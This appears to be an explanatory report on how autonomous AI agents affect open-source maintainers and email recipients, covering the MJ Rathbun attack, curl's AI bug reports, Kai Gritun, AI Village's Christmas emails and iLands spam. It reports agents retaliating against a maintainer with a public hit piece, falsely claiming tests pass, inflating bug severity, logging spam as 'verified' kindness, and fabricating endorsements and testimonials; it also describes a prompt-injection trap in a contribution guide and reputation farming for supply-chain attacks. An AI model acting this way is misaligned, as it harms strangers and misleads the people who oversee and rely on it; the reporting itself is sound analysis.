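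Feenberg is right that an outsider cannot prove autonomy, but his claim that there is "no evidence" for it goes too far, since the operator's statement is weak evidence. ResearcherZero's version is consistent with the 59 hours if the man was prompting an agent and not doing the work himself. It also explains the persona file, the item a dishonest operator could most easily have made up. Against Robinson, a commenter called Winter pointed out that people who have used OpenClaw consider the episode entirely possible, because the software has all the necessary abilities and its memory lasts long enough for a drawn-out campaign. Winter's point answers the doubt about whether an agent could have done it but leaves open whether this one did.

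404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more agnostic. It said there was "no way of knowing" from the information online whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. The outlet had emailed an address that seemed to belong to the agent and received no answer. Its assessment was fair at the time, before the activity data and the operator's statement appeared. Its suspicion came partly from Moltbook, which it said contained a lot of obviously human activity posing as impressive AI behavior.

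Évelyne, a reader of Shambaugh's fourth post, offered an explanation that falls between his categories. She thought the attack differed too much in tone from the rest of the blog to be the agent's own idea. In her scenario, the operator plays MJ Rathbun as a character, takes the rejection personally because it concerns what the character is, and uses a prompt or two to have the agent retaliate. This explanation doesn't require the operator to have planned on going viral, so it is compatible with Shambaugh's point that nobody could have expected the post to attract so much attention.

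### What the Moltbook study measured

Shambaugh cited an early study from Tsinghua University as evidence for a human impostor. He summarised it as finding that an estimated 54 percent of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots, though he said it was unclear whether this meant people prompting their agents or something more manual. The study, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), did not measure the share of activity that came from humans posing as bots.

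Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the site's first two weeks. Li assumed that an agent left alone wakes on a timer and so posts at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular times. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. The result, the coefficient of variation, is 0 for a perfectly regular poster and grows as the gaps become more uneven. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

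Only 9,838 agents had made the five posts that the calculation requires. Of these, 15.3 percent were classified as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. The famous figure is therefore a share of the 18 percent of agents that Li could classify, not of activity. "Human-influenced" also covers an operator who occasionally tells a genuine agent to post something, so even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of humans posing as agents.

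This test may also be wrong because an agent does not post every time it checks its feed. Suppose it checks at regular intervals and posts each time with probability p, independently of what it did before. The coefficient of variation of the time between posts is then the square root of 1 − p, whatever the length of the interval. An agent that posts at one check in ten scores about 0.95 with no human involved, and it would have to post at more than three checks in four to score below 0.5. If it posts more on some days than others, as it would when its feed is more interesting, its score can easily exceed 1.0.

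The length of the timer is also in question. Li assumes that agents check Moltbook at least four hours apart, which allows at most six checks a day. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the site instructs agents to check every 30 minutes. The site may have changed its instructions between the two studies. But Li's autonomous agents posted a median of 11.3 times a day, which is more than an agent could post if it woke six times and posted at most once each time.

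Li mainly checked the method against a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline after researchers found that its database was open to anyone. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. All agents then needed new credentials. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that human-run agents came back first because their owners were paying attention. Elsewhere, Li contradicts this by saying that regular posters increased over the next three days because timer-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before the humans did.

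The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than one second. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among 21 intervals, would score about 1.4 and count as human-influenced.

Li acknowledges several of these weaknesses. The study had no posts whose origin was known for certain, and the content of posts showed no relation to their timing. A careful operator could also imitate a timer. Li did the work in under three weeks with much help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

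Other parts of the study better support the sceptics. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in the first part of the study period, typically within seconds of each other when they commented on the same post, and Li thinks one person controlled them. Their timing was as regular as any on the site. Regular timing suggests that software is posting, but the software may be following a person's instructions. Li also found that the phrase "my human", which visitors had found touching, appeared in the instructions that Moltbook gave to every agent. MJ Rathbun's blogging also began with an instruction.

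A security failure left Moltbook's database open, so people could post as any agent there with very little effort. On GitHub, an impostor would have had to keep up the impersonation for 59 hours.

### Whether the answer matters

Shambaugh has argued from the start that the question matters less than people think, calling it "a distinction with little difference" in his second post. He reasoned that if somebody ordered the attack, one untraceable person with a hundred agents can harass thousands of people, and if nobody did, agents will attack people who get in their way. In his fourth post he adds that if an agent can drift into such behavior at random, somebody can easily produce it on purpose.

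Shambaugh is right about the damage to a reputation. A stranger who finds the post in ten years, or a chatbot that reads it for an employer, will react to the text the same way regardless of who ordered it. But he relied on the distinction himself. He writes that he was well prepared because he knew an agent had written the rant, so he did not take it as the work of an obsessive person who might want to hurt him physically. That reassurance holds only if nobody was directing the agent. A victim deciding whether to call the police, or whether to post their next talk's location online, needs to know whether someone was directing it.

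Whether the agent acted on its own also affects how much blame the operator deserves. One of Schneier's readers compared agents to cars and guns, whose users are responsible for what happens, and treated malice and negligence as matters of degree. The difference is large here. If the agent acted on its own, the operator failed to supervise it, but if the operator directed it, they used it to publicly shame a volunteer and then lied about having done so.

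A commenter called ag, replying to Shambaugh's second post, made the strongest case for caring about who did it. Ag argued that people who misuse agents benefit from the uncertainty because they can pass off deliberate acts as innocent errors that they are working to fix. Ag also disputed Shambaugh's point that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their websites, arguing that people would ask for an emotional response against discrimination rather than a hit piece. This is plausible, and it matters to developers, who might train a model not to turn on people when it meets a refusal but would struggle to spot a bad request phrased as a noble one. Ag was also sure that a human had done it deliberately, but had no better evidence than anyone else.

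If MJ Rathbun acted alone, then a person could surely get an agent to do the same on purpose, as Shambaugh says. But if somebody ordered the attack, researchers learn almost nothing from it about whether an unsupervised agent would produce one. The answer also affects how other maintainers should understand their risk, which grows with the number of careless operators if agents attack on their own and with the number of spiteful operators if people order the attacks.

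### The records that would settle it

Several records could answer the question. Most of them probably existed in February, and some may still exist.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could show | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript between the rejection and the attack | Operator | Any order or approval from the operator, and what the agent read just before it wrote the post | The operator could edit or invent it |
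| Messages between operator and agent in a chat app | Operator, perhaps also the app's company | The same orders, with times | The operator may have used another channel |
| Dated copies of SOUL.md | Operator, if they kept any | Whether the file was combative from the start or drifted | There may be no old copies |
| Logs of calls to the models | The model providers | The full text the model received when it wrote the attack, including the persona file | Several companies served the agent, and they may have deleted the logs |
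| Login records for crabby-rathbun | GitHub | Whether somebody was using the account through a web browser at the time | An order sent through the agent would leave no trace there |

Shambaugh asked for the history of the persona file. He also asked anyone who said the agent was theirs to prove it by sending him a unique key and posting the same key on one of MJ Rathbun's accounts. This is a good test of who controls an account, and it would have stopped pranksters from confessing, but it can't show whether the rest of a confession is true.

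A transcript alone would not fully prove that an agent acted on its own, because the operator could edit the file on their own computer. It would be convincing if it matched a record the operator could not alter, such as a provider's log of the same call at the same minute. A few projects avoid this problem by publishing everything as it happens. On AI Village, for example, anyone can read what the agents read and wrote. People who run agents at home have no reason to do this, and nobody asks them to until something goes wrong.

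## What have open-source maintainers learned from agents' pull requests and bug reports?

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was an extreme case. Most agents that contact maintainers only send code or bug reports, and maintainers have received enough of both to see patterns. But they usually can't tell whether a submission came from an agent working alone or from a person using AI as a tool.

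### Kai Gritun

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, got an email from a stranger named Kai Gritun. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the sender wrote "I'm an autonomous AI agent", claimed to have had at least six pull requests accepted in OpenClaw, and said it wanted to contribute to important projects. Lawson also works for Socket, a security company, which then published a report on the account.

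Gooding reports in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* that Kai Gritun, an AI agent, opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of joining GitHub. Maintainers merged several of them, including in Nx, which helps build large software projects, and in ESLint Plugin Unicorn, which checks JavaScript code. The GitHub account did not disclose that Kai Gritun was an agent.

The agent sent barely more than one pull request per project, so the pattern was visible only on the account's own page. The agent revealed itself by emailing someone who happened to work for a security company.

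Socket's concern is that someone could later use such an account for a supply chain attack, hiding harmful code in a component that many other programs use. A long list of accepted changes makes an account look trustworthy, and an agent can build one in days. The CSO Online headline calls this "reputation farming". But an attacker would be unlikely to want the agent to announce itself to strangers, so the email suggests that Kai Gritun's operator had a more ordinary purpose.

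### Curl's bug reports

Curl is a program that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, estimates that it has thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and game consoles. Its maintainers can't safely ignore anyone who claims to have found a security hole. From April 2019 they paid for such reports through a bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports.

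Most of the AI-written reports seem to have come from people who ran a model on curl's code and forwarded the output. Stenberg's posts are therefore better evidence of what models produce than of what agents do unsupervised.

One early report, posted on 28 December 2023, described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Nineteen minutes after posting his first reply, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the error. He asked for details, received more invented ones, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the answers but couldn't be sure.

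The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from a little over 15 percent in earlier years to below 5 percent in 2025. The Linux news site LWN lists several countermeasures that Stenberg tried. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people can open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments.

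Some AI-assisted reports were good by then. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish news report as saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred such reports that had led to corrections. In his weekly email of 17 October 2025, he wrote that the project had worked through 809 possible issues from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had fixed the roughly 15 percent that were real problems.

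The reports improved in March 2026, after curl had tried taking them on GitHub and gone back to HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) declared in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop, his word for junk reports, was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them involved AI. The share the team confirmed had returned to about 15 or 16 percent.

| Batch | Reports or findings | What the curl team confirmed |
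|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports up to about the end of 2023 | 415 | 64 vulnerabilities (15%) |
| Bounty reports in 2025 | At least twice the 2024 rate | Under 5% |
| ZeroPath and Aisle scans, October 2025 | 809 | About 15% real problems, not all of them vulnerabilities |
| Reports since March 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% in April |
| Scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | 5 | 1 vulnerability |
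| Trail of Bits review, June 2026 | 22 | 1 vulnerability within a week |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 vulnerabilities (11%) |

When someone asked what he had done to raise the quality, Stenberg replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In fact, the project had stopped paying for reports two months earlier, which may have driven off people who were only after money. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. They can't all have dropped a bounty that winter, so better models are the more likely cause. Reports dried up for a few weeks after the bounty ended, then returned at twice the old rate with no reward, so money wasn't what kept the volume up.

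Better reports meant more work for the maintainers. They can close a false report, but for a true one they have to write a patch and a test, find the version that introduced the flaw, and publish an advisory. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. He wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as in the almost seven years of its bug bounty.

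Most of these flaws are minor. But in September, Luna Tong at Anthropic used OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking open-source code, to find a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg calls it one of the project's worst in a long time, though he thinks a successful attack would be very difficult. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

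In November, after curl had signed up for OSS Scanner, the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs. The patch recommended for the last one would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. Since 41 of the 45 pointed to something real, Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The 11 percent confirmation rate is not directly comparable with earlier figures, because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

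### Counting pull requests

Bad pull requests were much less of a problem for curl. Stenberg said in January that about 200 automated jobs test each proposed change, so nobody has to review it until it passes. Most projects have fewer such checks.

Most large studies of agents' pull requests use a dataset called AIDev. It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026), and covers five coding products: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers often study only the 33,596 pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), to focus on projects that people use.

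Acceptance rates depend on what a study counts. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests, or 61 percent, in repositories with at least 500 stars. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) counted only pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licences, and found rates of 61.6 percent for Devin and 68.0 percent for Copilot. Projects rejected bug fixes more often. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that they had rejected 1,497 of 3,225 fixes by agents other than Codex, or 46 percent.

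The highest acceptance rate for agent-assisted pull requests comes from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), in which reviewers accepted 83.8 percent of them and 91.0 percent of human ones. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), the study compared pull requests made with Claude Code to human ones by the same authors in the same projects. These authors already contributed to the projects and presumably knew what the maintainers wanted, which probably explains much of the gap between 84 and 61 percent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a stranger's agent would fare.

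None of these studies captures agents like Kai Gritun well. Researchers identify AIDev's pull requests by the labels and author names that the five products leave, so they probably miss an agent that runs on another scaffold and posts under an ordinary account. The data is also old. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Copilot's record starts on 19 May 2025 and covers 11 active weeks, so it probably ends around August 2025. If pull requests have improved as much as curl's bug reports, these acceptance rates are out of date.

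The studies also looked at why projects reject agents' work. For *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), two researchers developed categories from 100 rejected pull requests, then each labelled 250 more. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, most of the rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. Maintainers were also less likely to merge large changes. The study of bug fixes sorted a random sample of 306 rejections into 14 reasons, some about whether the project wanted the fix and others about whether the code worked.

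Maintainers write down only some of the agent behavior they see. An abandoned pull request is weak evidence about an agent's conduct, because a reviewer who never replied may have found the code bad or may just have been busy. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* excluded 1,249 of its 11,048 pull requests, about one in nine, because no human had commented on them.

Duplicates are easier to explain. In *An Actual AI Bot Responds to 'How to Attract AI Bots'*, an agent called Bob, who blogs as timetobuildbob, describes finding work by sorting repositories by their number of open issues. If many agents choose work in similar ways, they will end up fixing the same bugs.

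### How maintainers recognise an agent

Some agents sign their changes. Claude, for example, can add a line to each one naming itself as a co-author. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how this made Claude's pull requests easy to spot at AutoGPT, an open-source agent project. But an operator can turn the signature off.

Without one, maintainers go by style. Stenberg recognises AI-written reports by their length, their wording and their repeated explanations. He also gets near-identical reports from different people, too detailed for two humans to have written independently. As with MJ Rathbun's posts, style doesn't show whether an agent or a person sent the text. When he was still fighting AI slop, Stenberg noted that some reporters only use AI to translate, and their findings may be good.

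Punkpeye maintains awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools that AI models can connect to. In Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026), the maintainer describes how pull requests rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more, with descriptions that seemed to follow a template. Someone on a chat server jokingly suggested prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model will read so that the model follows them. Punkpeye then added a note to CONTRIBUTING.md, the file that tells contributors how to submit changes, offering automated agents a faster merge if they put three robot emoji at the end of the pull request's title.

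In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emoji. Punkpeye's impression was that another eight came from agents that hadn't followed the instruction, which would bring the share to about 70 percent.

The count is also inexact. A human could have added the emoji to get the promised fast track, and the trap misses any agent that doesn't read the file or reads it but doesn't add the emoji. A listing is free advertising and takes only a few lines to add, so this repository probably attracts far more agents than most, and the 70 percent figure is weak evidence about open source in general.

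Other maintainers doubt that the method would work for them. In a discussion titled *doc: add LLM section to CONTRIBUTING.md* (2026), a maintainer of Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, objected that bots don't read that file. According to Bob's account, its scaffold automatically loads AGENTS.md and a similar file, CLAUDE.md, but reads CONTRIBUTING.md only when told to. At least 21 submitters to punkpeye's list evidently did read its CONTRIBUTING.md, perhaps because an agent needs to know the required format to add an entry.

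Punkpeye's note was also a lie, since he uses the emoji to put human submissions first. When StarryWorm (2026) proposed a similar trap for Godot, a game engine, another maintainer asked whether anyone had shown that a trick works better than openly requiring agents to identify themselves. StarryWorm knew of no such test. A project could easily run one by alternating the two notes from week to week. An honest request doesn't teach agents' operators to distrust contribution guides, but people quickly stop answering honestly when the answer counts against them, as happened with curl's declaration form.

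Punkpeye later asked the agents how they were set up and published several of their answers. The answers may be unreliable, but most maintainers never learn even that much about the scaffold behind a pull request.

### The agent's conduct and the operator's motives

Even when a maintainer knows that an agent wrote a submission, it is hard to tell which parts of the behavior come from the agent and which from the operator who started it. It helps to ask whether the behavior served the operator, and whether it continues once the operator no longer has a reason to want it.

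Punkpeye found that some agents claim their checks are passing when they aren't. The checks run on Glama's own website, so the maintainer can easily see that the claim is false, and a person trying to cheat would gain little by making it. Shapira and colleagues saw similar false reports in their laboratory. This behavior probably comes from the agents, although an operator who tells an agent to get a submission merged at any cost may encourage it.

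AI models seem to be poor at judging how serious a bug is, for reasons that have little to do with money. Exaggerated severity looked at first like the operator's doing, because a bounty hunter has an obvious reason to label everything critical, but it continued when there was no bounty. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws, used it to scan curl. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team agreed with one. OSS Scanner's 45 claims in November had the same problem. Anthropic ran that scan and had no reward to win, though a long list of findings is good publicity. Stenberg adds that human reporters are bad at judging severity too.

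Whether an agent follows up on its contributions depends largely on its setup. Some of punkpeye's agents answered review comments, and at least one signed up for an account and configured a software container to pass the site's checks. Others never returned after he gave them careful feedback. A scaffold that regularly checks for replies, as MJ Rathbun's did, will keep an agent in the conversation, while an agent that runs once and stops will seem to have lost interest. The operator chose the setup, perhaps without thinking about it.

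Arguing back is less distinctive of agents than the matplotlib case suggests. When Stenberg ended the bounty, he complained of human reporters, some of them surely using AI, who would go to extremes to defend a finding but wouldn't help fix it.

Operators decide where an agent goes and what it is for. Most of the agents Punkpeye encountered were there to get someone's project onto a well-known list. HackerOne's figures show that reports to curl rose sharply over the year before its bounty ended, while reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid, stayed roughly flat or fell slightly. This complicates the common assumption that the bounty was the motive at curl. Stenberg still suspects money played a large part and doesn't know why curl suffered more than others.

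Reputation is another motive for reporting bugs, even without a bounty. A confirmed flaw gets a CVE number, a public identifier that a security researcher can list as an achievement. One reporter wanted a number for a bug that the curl project considered too improbable to deserve one, and appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE sided with curl in June 2026, more than four months after the dispute reached the project. Nothing in Stenberg's account suggests that AI was involved. People sought credit for bug reports before agents existed, but agents have made it easier to do so.

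### Closing the door, or putting conditions on it

GitHub acknowledged the problem in February 2026 with *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*. The title refers to 1993, when a permanent stream of new users overwhelmed the older internet forums. GitHub argues that contributing used to take effort, which filtered for people who cared about a project, and that this effort has now largely disappeared. According to SoftwareSeni's *What GitHub and the OSS Ecosystem Are Building to Protect Maintainers*, repository owners can now restrict pull requests to approved collaborators, turn them off, or temporarily limit who can comment during a surge in activity. GitHub planned further tools, including a way to delete pull requests.

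codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* reports that Ladybird, a new web browser, and codex, OpenAI's coding tool, stopped taking outside pull requests in 2026. Ladybird's announcement says "A substantial patch used to imply substantial effort", and that effort used to be a fair sign of good faith. A browser also handles untrusted material from the whole internet, so a single well-hidden flaw in a contribution could be enough for an attacker. Tldraw, which makes online whiteboard software, also stopped accepting outside contributions after a wave of AI submissions in late 2025, according to the trade publication LeadDev.

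Closing a project to outside contributors stops bad agents, but it also turns away newcomers, and the project can no longer set aside easy tasks for them like the one MJ Rathbun took.

More projects seem to prefer rules about people, like matplotlib's. The digital rights group EFF requires contributors to understand the code they submit and wants humans to write the comments and documentation. Kyverno, a tool for managing rules on cloud systems, adopted an AI policy because its maintainers no longer had enough attention for reviews, according to CNCF's *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026). Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 67 projects and found that rules about AI are scattered across contribution guides, security policies and repository instructions, and that the strictest are total bans.

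Requiring contributors to understand their code is easier to enforce than banning AI, because a reviewer can ask a question and judge the answer. But it doesn't reliably detect agents, since a good model can explain a change it has just written, and some of the agents on punkpeye's list already respond to review feedback. The rule mainly catches people who paste in code they have never read.

AutoGPT takes the opposite approach and treats outside agents as free computing power. According to Andrea Griffiths's article on GitHub's blog (2026), contributors must use a template, include a test plan, and meet a required level of automated test coverage. Before marking a reviewer's comment as resolved, they must cite the commit that dealt with it, which lets the reviewer check claims that the work is finished. AutoGPT also uses its contributor licence agreement, which contributors must sign, to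 detect whether a human is present, though an agent that can sign up for an account and configure a container could probably get past this check. The maintainers learned that better documentation did nothing, because agents read only what is in the directory where they are working, so they moved their instructions into files beside the code.

Maintainers also run AI themselves. Curl uses Copilot and another AI reviewer on incoming pull requests, alongside human reviewers, and Stenberg says the project would merge more bugs without the AI reviewers. In June, the security firm Trail of Bits began pairing its engineers, who use OpenAI's models, with maintainers to sort real flaws from plausible false alarms. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. At curl, one engineer produced 22 issues in a week, and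 Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 June that the team was treating one as a vulnerability. With this arrangement, maintainers know who is responsible for a report and whom to ask about it, even when an AI found the bug.

Curl never banned AI-assisted reports. Stenberg argues that ignoring a real vulnerability because a machine found it would leave users exposed. He asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves, because he thinks anyone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences hasn't understood it. Since 26 October 2026, curl has also handled all but the most serious reports in public so that volunteers can help assess them, though this gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws.

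In July the project took no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while and says the maintainers felt relieved within days. He ignored the one report that reached his private email that month. He is also on the security teams of a few other projects that kept accepting reports, and reports to those projects hardly slowed.

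## What do recipients of agents' messages and website operators find out?

Maintainers receive agents' work in one place, where they can compare submissions. A person who gets an email from an agent usually has only that email. How much they can learn from it depends on how much traceable information the operator has left, and the operators of AI Village left an unusually large amount.

### The Christmas emails

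AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives AI models from several developers a computer each, a Google account and a shared group chat, and usually sets them a new goal every week. On 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, asked ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. In his message, which Sage reprints in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he told them that an act would count only if they had confirmation that the person appreciated it.

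The agents mostly sent thank-you emails and confirmed that the emails had gone out. Under a procedure they called "Law M", they looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then checked the sent folder. They had logged 118 "verified" acts by the end of Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. The only confirmed warm reply had come from a woman with a chair-caning business in Canada, so the count under Binksmith's rule was closer to one than to 157.

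Dan Abramov, a programmer known for his work on the React library, told Claude Opus 4.5 that spamming people is not a kindness. He asked it to tell all the other agents this and to confirm that it had. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop."

These details come from a summary that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Sage's website, which carries a warning about inaccuracies. At least one of the summary's times looks wrong. It puts both complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but Opus's own log shows that it emailed van Rossum at 10:28 a.m. Pacific time (18:28 UTC). In its reaction to the complaints, Opus also mentioned "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced on 26 December, so it probably read them that day.

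### Rebuilding one email from the logs

Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding, also got one of these emails and posted a screenshot with a furious reply. The footer included AI Village's name and web address and a warning that the project publishes its conversations. Simon Willison used these details to start investigating, as he explains in Willison (2025), *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*.

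Willison couldn't easily find the email in the project's replay page, but he noticed the page loading what looked like full transcripts in the background. He used his own tool to open the page in an automated browser, wait ten seconds, and save everything it had loaded to a file. Then he had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, split up the file, search it for Pike's name, and put the relevant entries in order.

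At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Opus reported that it had found Pike's email address. GitHub lets people hide their email address on their profile, but adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change shows it as raw text, with the author's email address at the top. Opus then needed several sessions to fill in Gmail's form. One ended before it typed a subject, another before it typed the body, and a third before it clicked Send. It sent the email at 18:43.

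The agent's log is weak evidence by itself, but Pike's screenshot shows the same subject line and an arrival time of 5:43 a.m. Sydney time, which is 18:43 UTC. The log and the screenshot are held by different people, and their times agree to the minute. Nobody has been able to make this kind of check for MJ Rathbun.

The logs also help establish who chose Pike. Binksmith set the goal, and Sage says the agents then worked almost entirely on their own. The agent picked Pike as a "legendary figure" and was already considering Linus Torvalds and Brendan Eich for its next email. Another agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had emailed both of them the day before, although Binksmith had warned the agents not to cluster on the same attempt.

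### What the operator learned from the complaints

Sage's staff and the public could have read every one of these emails as the agents wrote them, but they didn't know how the recipients would react. Binksmith wrote in his reply to Willison that people had been more negative than Sage would have predicted. He told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and on 26 December he also barred them from commenting or opening pull requests on GitHub. Some agents were already preparing to do that instead of sending email.

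Binksmith defended giving the agents email accounts because Sage wants to see how well they handle real tasks such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, found this reply breezy. Willison argues that a person should make any decision to take up a stranger's time, and that Sage missed this point when it worried earlier about mistakes in its agents' emails. Binksmith is probably right that one email wastes little time, but that is a poor guide to how much time people would lose if many operators adopted the practice at once.

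Sage has since moved towards Willison's position. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, agents must now submit the recipient and text of any message to a stranger, and staff approve it only if it offers that person substantial value. Sage introduced the rule because the agents often overestimated the value of their messages to people or didn't consider it. The rule still relies on the agents' cooperation because, as Willison pointed out, an agent with a browser could sign up for another email account.

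The emails carried the name of the model, and Willison saw angry people blame Anthropic, which had no role in running the project. Rich Hickey, who created the Clojure programming language, got a similar email and posted an open letter, *Thanks AI!*, addressed to the "purveyors" of AI in general. The email, as he reprinted it, carried only the name Claude Haiku 4.5. Hickey's post doesn't mention AI Village, but the email very probably came from there, because Haiku was one of the project's busiest senders that week and was writing to well-known programmers.

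### Claims about people who never saw them

Sage already knew that its agents wrote unreliable emails. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes how four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. The agents made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody. Willison quoted an earlier version of the article, in which the agents had "sent" all 300.

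The agents had built a tool to help people find out which benefits they qualify for and were promoting it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent refusals to two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. The agents wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, that Heifer had tested how fast it loaded (another agent had done that), and finally that Heifer had adopted it.

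Anyone at Heifer would have recognised these claims as false, but the agents were sending them to other organisations, which had no particular reason to ask Heifer. Neither side would have found out from its own mail what the agents were doing.

The transcripts show where the error began and how it spread. Tekofsky found no passage in which an agent planned to deceive anyone, and she declines to call the claims lies. Claude Opus 4.1's notes contained both a record of its rejection by Heifer and Sonnet's claim of social proof, but nothing that reconciled the two. A recipient who caught the falsehood would probably have assumed the sender was dishonest.

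In emails about a puzzle game, the agents invented player counts and testimonials from teachers. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, but that is too few to show that it would have stayed truthful over dozens, especially since Tekofsky noticed that the Claude agents typically took five to ten emails to drift from the facts.

### Fifty emails from one platform

The agents of iLands, a platform that opened on 27 July 2026, were easier to trace because their emails came from the company's own domain. iLands users create an agent with a name, a personality and goals. According to Inc. Russia, which summarises a report in *Nature*, the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others. An agent goes dormant when it runs out of tokens. Its user can buy more, or the agent can earn them by selling services.

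In September, Ernie Smith, who writes a newsletter about internet history, got an email from an agent called Leo Ashford. It corrected a poem on his website's error page, which repeats a myth about how the 404 error got its number, and offered to do research for him. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes how he got more than a dozen of these emails in three days, most asking for around $25. Smith traced the domain to the company and found a post by its founder, Kaixin Tang, about agents paying for their own tokens. Smith is a freelancer, so the agents were competing with him for the kind of work he does for a living. He asked Tang for comment and got no answer.

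*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that journalists at 404 Media got three more emails from agents in the few hours they spent writing the article. One agent offered, for a fee, to describe what it saw on city surveillance cameras exposed on the internet. If it really was watching the cameras, the people on them were bystanders too, and they had no way of finding out that an agent was watching them.

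The philosopher Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, counted about 40 emails in a week and later told *Nature* that he'd had more than 50. After he posted about them, Tang apologised and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". The company added an unsubscribe link and said it was looking at rate limits and ways to keep several agents from contacting the same person.

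Only Tang's company holds the records that could support this claim. It is plausible, because thousands of agents with the same need for money and similar models could easily settle on the same sales pitch and the same professor without anyone coordinating them. But Tang also said that users buy about 80 percent of the tokens, so the agents have human backers who may have told some of them to find customers. The platform also makes an agent's survival depend on income, so unsolicited sales pitches were predictable even if nobody ordered them. Tang's co-founder, Lijin Chen, told *Nature* that she hadn't expected agents to look for research partners, which is easier to believe than not expecting them to look for customers.

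Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that an iLands agent asked Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, for data on possibly fraudulent research papers. The agent identified itself as an AI and promised not to share the data. Barnett refused because the data was sensitive and he didn't know where it would end up. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes similar uncertainty about a fairly courteous email from an agent called Christopher, which told him that "no is a complete answer". He couldn't tell whether a person was using software to contact him or the software had decided to, or who would be responsible for the exchange if he answered.

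### Do agents care about consciousness?

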